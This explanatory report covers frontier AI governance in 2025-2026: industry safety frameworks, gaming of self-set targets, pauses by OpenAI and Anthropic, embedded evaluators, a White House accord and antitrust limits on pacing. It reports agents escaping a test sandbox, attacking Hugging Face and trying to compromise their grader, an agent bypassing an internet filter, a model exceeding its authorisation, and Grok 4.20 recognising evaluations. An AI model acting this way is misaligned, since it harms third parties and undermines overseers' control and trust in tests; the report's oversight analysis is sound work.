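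Much of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI builds on what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, and found relevant statements from at least five of them for most of the safety and security measures. A law of this kind can bring weaker companies up to the level of the rest, but it gives the leading companies less reason to go further.

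#### The disappearance of xAI's number

xAI's framework illustrates one effect of giving legal force to a self-written promise. In August 2025 the company had focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its revised framework, which xAI (2025) wrote to comply with California's law, quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, under which the threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law thus replaced a company's definition with a common and somewhat stricter one.

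The December version kept the 50% limit on dishonest answers. California could then, in principle, have penalised xAI for exceeding it. Six months later, xAI (2026) issued another version that used the terms of the EU code and omitted the limit. It also omitted a requirement that models answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Instead, xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after weighing all the available evidence.

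xAI may have had good reasons. MASK was a poor guide to catastrophic risk, and by then the company was running more kinds of test. But a regulator can prove much more easily that 71.9 is greater than 50 than that a company misjudged what was acceptable. A penalty for breaching a self-set number gives the company a reason to remove it, much as players in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment could avoid penalties by making loose pledges.

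#### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but Gallagher says the separate document it wrote to comply with the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the framework, because the company wrote it to be easy to comply with.

Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of best practice, including where it went beyond the law. There is a reasonable case for keeping voluntary policies separate from legal requirements. If every ambitious plan became legally binding on publication, companies would publish fewer of them, and outsiders would know less about what they intended. However, the public may mistake the detailed policy for the one the law enforces.

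The fines are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion when Gallagher wrote, and at that rate it would earn $1 million in less than half an hour. A company found to have broken the law could still lose customers and staff, so the deterrent is larger than the fine alone.

Gallagher reports a counterargument from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks California was right not to prescribe the content of frameworks because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to choose the best standards. She agrees that legislators should not write technical standards but doubts the companies should either. Her model is American accounting, in which an expert non-profit body writes the rules under the oversight of a federal regulator, but no such body exists for frontier AI.

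### Whether common targets are harder to game

The English health targets were common targets set by someone else, but organisations still gamed them widely. They could do so because they collected much of the data and decided how to classify their patients. AI developers would have the same opportunity if they all adopted one threshold and each ran its own tests.

Developers that set their own targets have more ways to meet the wording without serving the purpose. xAI chose a limit that its main model already met, made an exception after seeing a result, and later removed the limit. An ambulance service could alter its records to meet a response-time limit, but it could not raise the limit or exempt its newest vehicles.

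Common targets also make gaming easier to detect. Inspectors could compare ambulance services because all of them used the same limit, and a service that graded half its calls as life-threatening stood out from one that graded a tenth that way. Outsiders cannot compare AI developers like this when the developers use different tests and definitions.

On the other hand, a flaw in a common target affects everyone who adopts it. If all developers adopted MASK, they would all have a reason to improve their scores on it, whether or not this made their models safer. Bevan and Hood also describe a threshold effect, in which a target gives organisations that do better than it requires a reason to let their performance decline. Under a 50% limit, a developer whose models lied 10% of the time would gain nothing from keeping the rate that low.

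A third problem arises when whoever sets the targets raises them after a good year. Managers in the Soviet Union learned to exceed their production plans only slightly, because a large success would bring a harder plan. A developer might similarly hold back its best safety results if it expected them to become the industry's minimum.

### Several measures, outside auditors and undisclosed tests

Using several measures makes it harder to improve one result by making others worse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that dishonest answers fell to 27%, which the company thought better instruction-following might explain. xAI blamed the same ability for a worse result that a measure of honesty alone would have missed. When the instructions encouraged misuse, the model cooperated in 32% of audit scenarios, twice the rate for Grok 4.

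Adding more measures doesn't help much if only a few have consequences. The star ratings used about 50 indicators, but managers still concentrated on the key targets. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent distortion when important parts of the job go unmeasured.

Ministers were unsure how much of the improvement was real, a problem that outside auditors can address. An auditor could check raw results, confirm that the company tested the version it released, and decide disputed cases such as GPT-5.3-Codex before launch. To do this, the auditor needs access to the data and the authority to interpret the rules. Without that authority, the auditor would have to accept the company's reading of an ambiguous rule and could confirm only that the company had followed it.

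Keeping test questions secret gives developers less chance to prepare a model for them. In a hypothetical case, a model that has learned the answers to 200 published questions would fail almost none of them, but about 30 of 100 new ones.

If companies object that they can't comply with a test they haven't seen, an evaluator could publish the danger it is testing for and its general method in advance, and release the questions afterwards. Bevan and Hood answer a similar objection with the example of speed cameras. Drivers know the speed limit and may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are working. Bevan and Hood also recommend unannounced visits, partly because staff often tip off inspectors about problems that no statistic would reveal.

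AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes them harder to evaluate. xAI found that Grok 4.20 expressed awareness of being evaluated in 9% of xAI's audit scenarios, and could not rule out that the model sometimes noticed without mentioning it. Keeping a test secret from the developer is therefore not enough if the model can still distinguish it from ordinary use.

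## Pauses and matching promises among developers in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their work in 2026, although no law required them to. Most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong, and there is no public evidence that either company paused because a rival had.

### What stopped and why

The most serious incident happened at OpenAI in July, when about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) escaped from the closed environment of a hacking test. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and agents also tried to compromise the system grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight.

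| Announced or reported | What stopped | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August, OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that fell short of stronger controls | Until the controls were in place | A written threshold, and probably the July incident |
| 18 August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The July incident |
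| 31 August, Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, at least for the environments | Probably its own incidents |
| By 25 September, OpenAI | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards | A new incident |
| 28 September, OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Internal test results |
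| 30 November, Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training | Precaution |

A written threshold contributed to OpenAI's pause of 7 August. The company could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capability. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had paused internal work that did not meet its strengthened controls. But Holland & Knight list the pause among the consequences of the Hugging Face attack, so the threshold may not have been enough to cause it by itself.

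OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had also broken into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments. Anthropic has reported four such cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume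 only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition it would judge for itself.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer holding back a finished product. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The results stopped the release before the public used the model, as an if-then commitment is supposed to do. However, the report gave no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have allowed the release.

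Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. He said the delay had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic could extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied with its progress.

It is harder to tell whether expected regulation was a trigger. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following a law that he wants Congress to pass, so the delay was partly a demonstration. OpenAI came under more direct legal pressure in November, when California sued it. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI announced its agreements with outside assessors the same week,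 but it had been working on them since at least October.

### From the employees' letter to a matching pledge

Employees had asked for help with the competitive problem before their employers did. In July, 1,386 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow frontier AI, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. This is the position of a conditional cooperator, who will slow down if others do, but the employees could not promise that on behalf of their companies.

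Amodei took up the idea in his September essay. In 2023, he had thought slowing down made little sense because models could not yet act independently or deceive people in any significant way, which left researchers little to study. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk. He added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Amodei proposed three steps:

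1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
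3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, a step that the American and Chinese dialogue has barely begun.

The steps need not happen in strict order, but the first would make the others easier to verify. A company that promises to slow down does little to reassure its rivals if they can't see whether it has done so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is likewise harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities.

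Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman replied the same day, saying that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too. Musk also backed Amodei's call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis endorsed a variation, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

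These executives agreed on less than the headlines implied. Under Musk's version, companies would keep developing more capable models internally while the public used older ones. That could protect people from misuse, but rivals would wait longer to see each new model, which would make secret racing more attractive.

Altman matched only the promise on evaluators. It was the easiest one to match, because a company can let evaluators in without slowing down or agreeing on a pace with anyone. It also set no measurable standard, since "employee-like access" could mean anything from access to every internal message to a few approved interviews.

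### Whether the evaluators were in place by December

Outside evaluators were working with both companies by December, but with less access than the September promises suggested.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a large consulting firm, in early October. Anthropic pays for the work and already had a business partnership with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

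METR followed in mid-October with a team of six. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but doubted that six people could audit a frontier developer, because they would have to read a huge volume of internal documents while designing their own tests. He contrasted this with large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners. Amodei confirmed on 30 November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

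METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from a separate project that had started earlier, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, partly to avoid giving others a guide to going faster. Evaluators can therefore learn things that rivals would need to know but not be free to share them.

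In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, employees who fear dismissal are likely to tell evaluators less.

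On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
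| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting training runs by examining models' internal workings | Not given | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

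Mowshowitz considers these useful projects by credible organisations, but not what Altman promised. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors bargain for slightly better access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public pledge.

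Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo interviews, and that Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for access to models, documents and researchers. Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the parties' own announcements describe these restrictions.

Some of the terms protect the assessors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. According to ITPro, OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans longer embedded engagements. In his commentary on the second pacing essay, Mowshowitz concludes that neither laboratory has given the full access it promised, and he suspects that protecting intellectual property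 is one reason.

### Whether any company slowed because another did

OpenAI's August pauses came before Amodei's essay, and its September pause had a separate cause. Anthropic's training delay came after the essay, but Amodei did not make it conditional on a rival's conduct.

A rival's accident may have influenced developers more than a rival's promise did. In September, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Anthropic's later security work may therefore be partly a response to OpenAI's failure. If so, Anthropic was learning from a rival's mistake, not rewarding its restraint.

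Other companies kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November. These releases show that the call for pacing did not stop companies from selling new models, but they are a poor guide to the current speed of development, because companies may have trained the models months earlier.

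METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, a company working at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year would make as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old rate.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it if it stopped work completely for six weeks while its rivals continued at the same speed.

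Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Even this critic accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October, and false statements to investors carry legal risk. The article also cites Amodei's statement in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months.

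### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September made outside assessment a common commitment, after developers had promised it individually. President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the Seoul commitments, were not among the six companies.

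The text fills about a page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it, including four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
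2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Each layer is meant to make up for failures in the others. If a monitoring system missed an agent that had reached the internet, the internal team might notice the gap. If that team kept quiet under pressure to launch, the auditor could report the problem to directors who do not run the product. But the last layer works only if the directors are willing to delay a launch, and the accord does not specify what they must do about a serious finding.

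The accord's original text also had no deadlines, penalties or supervising agency. National Law Review notes that it did not name auditors, define independence or require companies to publish the results. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report private. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord includes no risk thresholds or promise to stop.

#### The arguments for and against it

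The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, praises the accord for letting companies change their controls as models change and choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If a model causes harm, the audit record could help a court distinguish an accident from negligence.

Because the promises are public, they may also be partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised independent audits and never held them could face a case. This would work best for promises that are easy to verify. The FTC could establish whether a company had hired an auditor much more easily than whether its controls were "robust", and Cato asks who would decide what counts as robust.

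Cato also argues that a new developer that never signed would have no promise to break, and that smaller companies had no say in a standard that courts might later apply to them. It adds that the signatories do not know whether a favourable audit would protect them from government action or what sanctions they might face.

The accord may also require little that its signatories do not already do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that developers already test their models, hire people to attack them and publish safety assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators 17 days before the accord. This objection is strongest against the first layer and weaker against the second, since most of the frameworks that SaferAI graded scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company without an internal audit team or an outside auditor would have to change its practices,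 even if it could choose a lenient auditor.

Another possible benefit is legislation. The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, though that wording does not commit them to support such a law. National Law Review suggests that Congress could keep the four layers and add standards for auditors' independence, reporting and corrections. Trump, however, told companies to police themselves.

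#### What the signatories have done since

OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced agreements with four assessors, which are the clearest action linked to the accord so far. But Altman had already made a stronger promise about evaluators, so OpenAI may now be using the accord as an easier standard to meet.

Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

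On 3 December, the companies set the deadlines that had been missing. They agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, CNA reports.

The new dates leave open how demanding the standards will be. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices, but unless they agree on more, each could satisfy the January deadline with minimum standards of its own.

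### Competition law and agreements to slow down

Developers that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several companies agreed to delay every new model by three months, customers would wait longer for better products and the companies would face less pressure to improve. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court might see this as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, even if the companies' motive was safety.

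Existing exceptions are narrow. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages that registered joint research ventures can face, but Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for a pacing agreement. In December 2024, federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors and, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, had not replaced them by July 2026.

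Miller reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin providing assurance. Both positions make sense, because OpenAI can admit evaluators without an agreement with its rivals but cannot set a joint limit alone.

Four subscribers to AI services soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's company) and Google (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They argue that the companies agreed to slow development, that this coordination began with the July letter, and that slower development would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Tom's Hardware, they accept that AI development should slow for safety, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint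 for individual accountability".

The plaintiffs have to show an agreement. Companies may lawfully make similar decisions independently, and the public statements of September set no common pace. The evidence that no company slowed down in response to a rival would also help the defendants, although it disappoints anyone who hoped developers would reciprocate.

Critics also worry that companies could use safety rules against competitors. aicentral argues that a developer that helps set a threshold can influence when a rival's model is allowed onto the market. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks without one.

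European competition law raises similar questions. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites a 2021 case in which the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. The case differs from a pause in AI development because the carmakers limited a technology that would have reduced harm, while AI developers would be limiting one that they say could cause harm. But it shows that an agreement about technical development can break competition law even if it doesn't fix prices.

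Lawyers disagree about whether safety cooperation needs new legislation. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to several contributors, and one answer it offered was that existing principles can already identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. On those grounds, sharing a method for detecting stolen model weights would be much easier to defend than a joint limit on how fast models improve.

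A public promise to slow down if a named rival does the same would give conditional cooperators the assurance they need, but if the rival accepted, a court might treat the exchange as an agreement. A company that delays its own model without waiting for an answer runs much less legal risk. Until Congress or the agencies clarify the rules, competition law therefore favours self-set delays like Anthropic's over the common limits in Amodei's second step.
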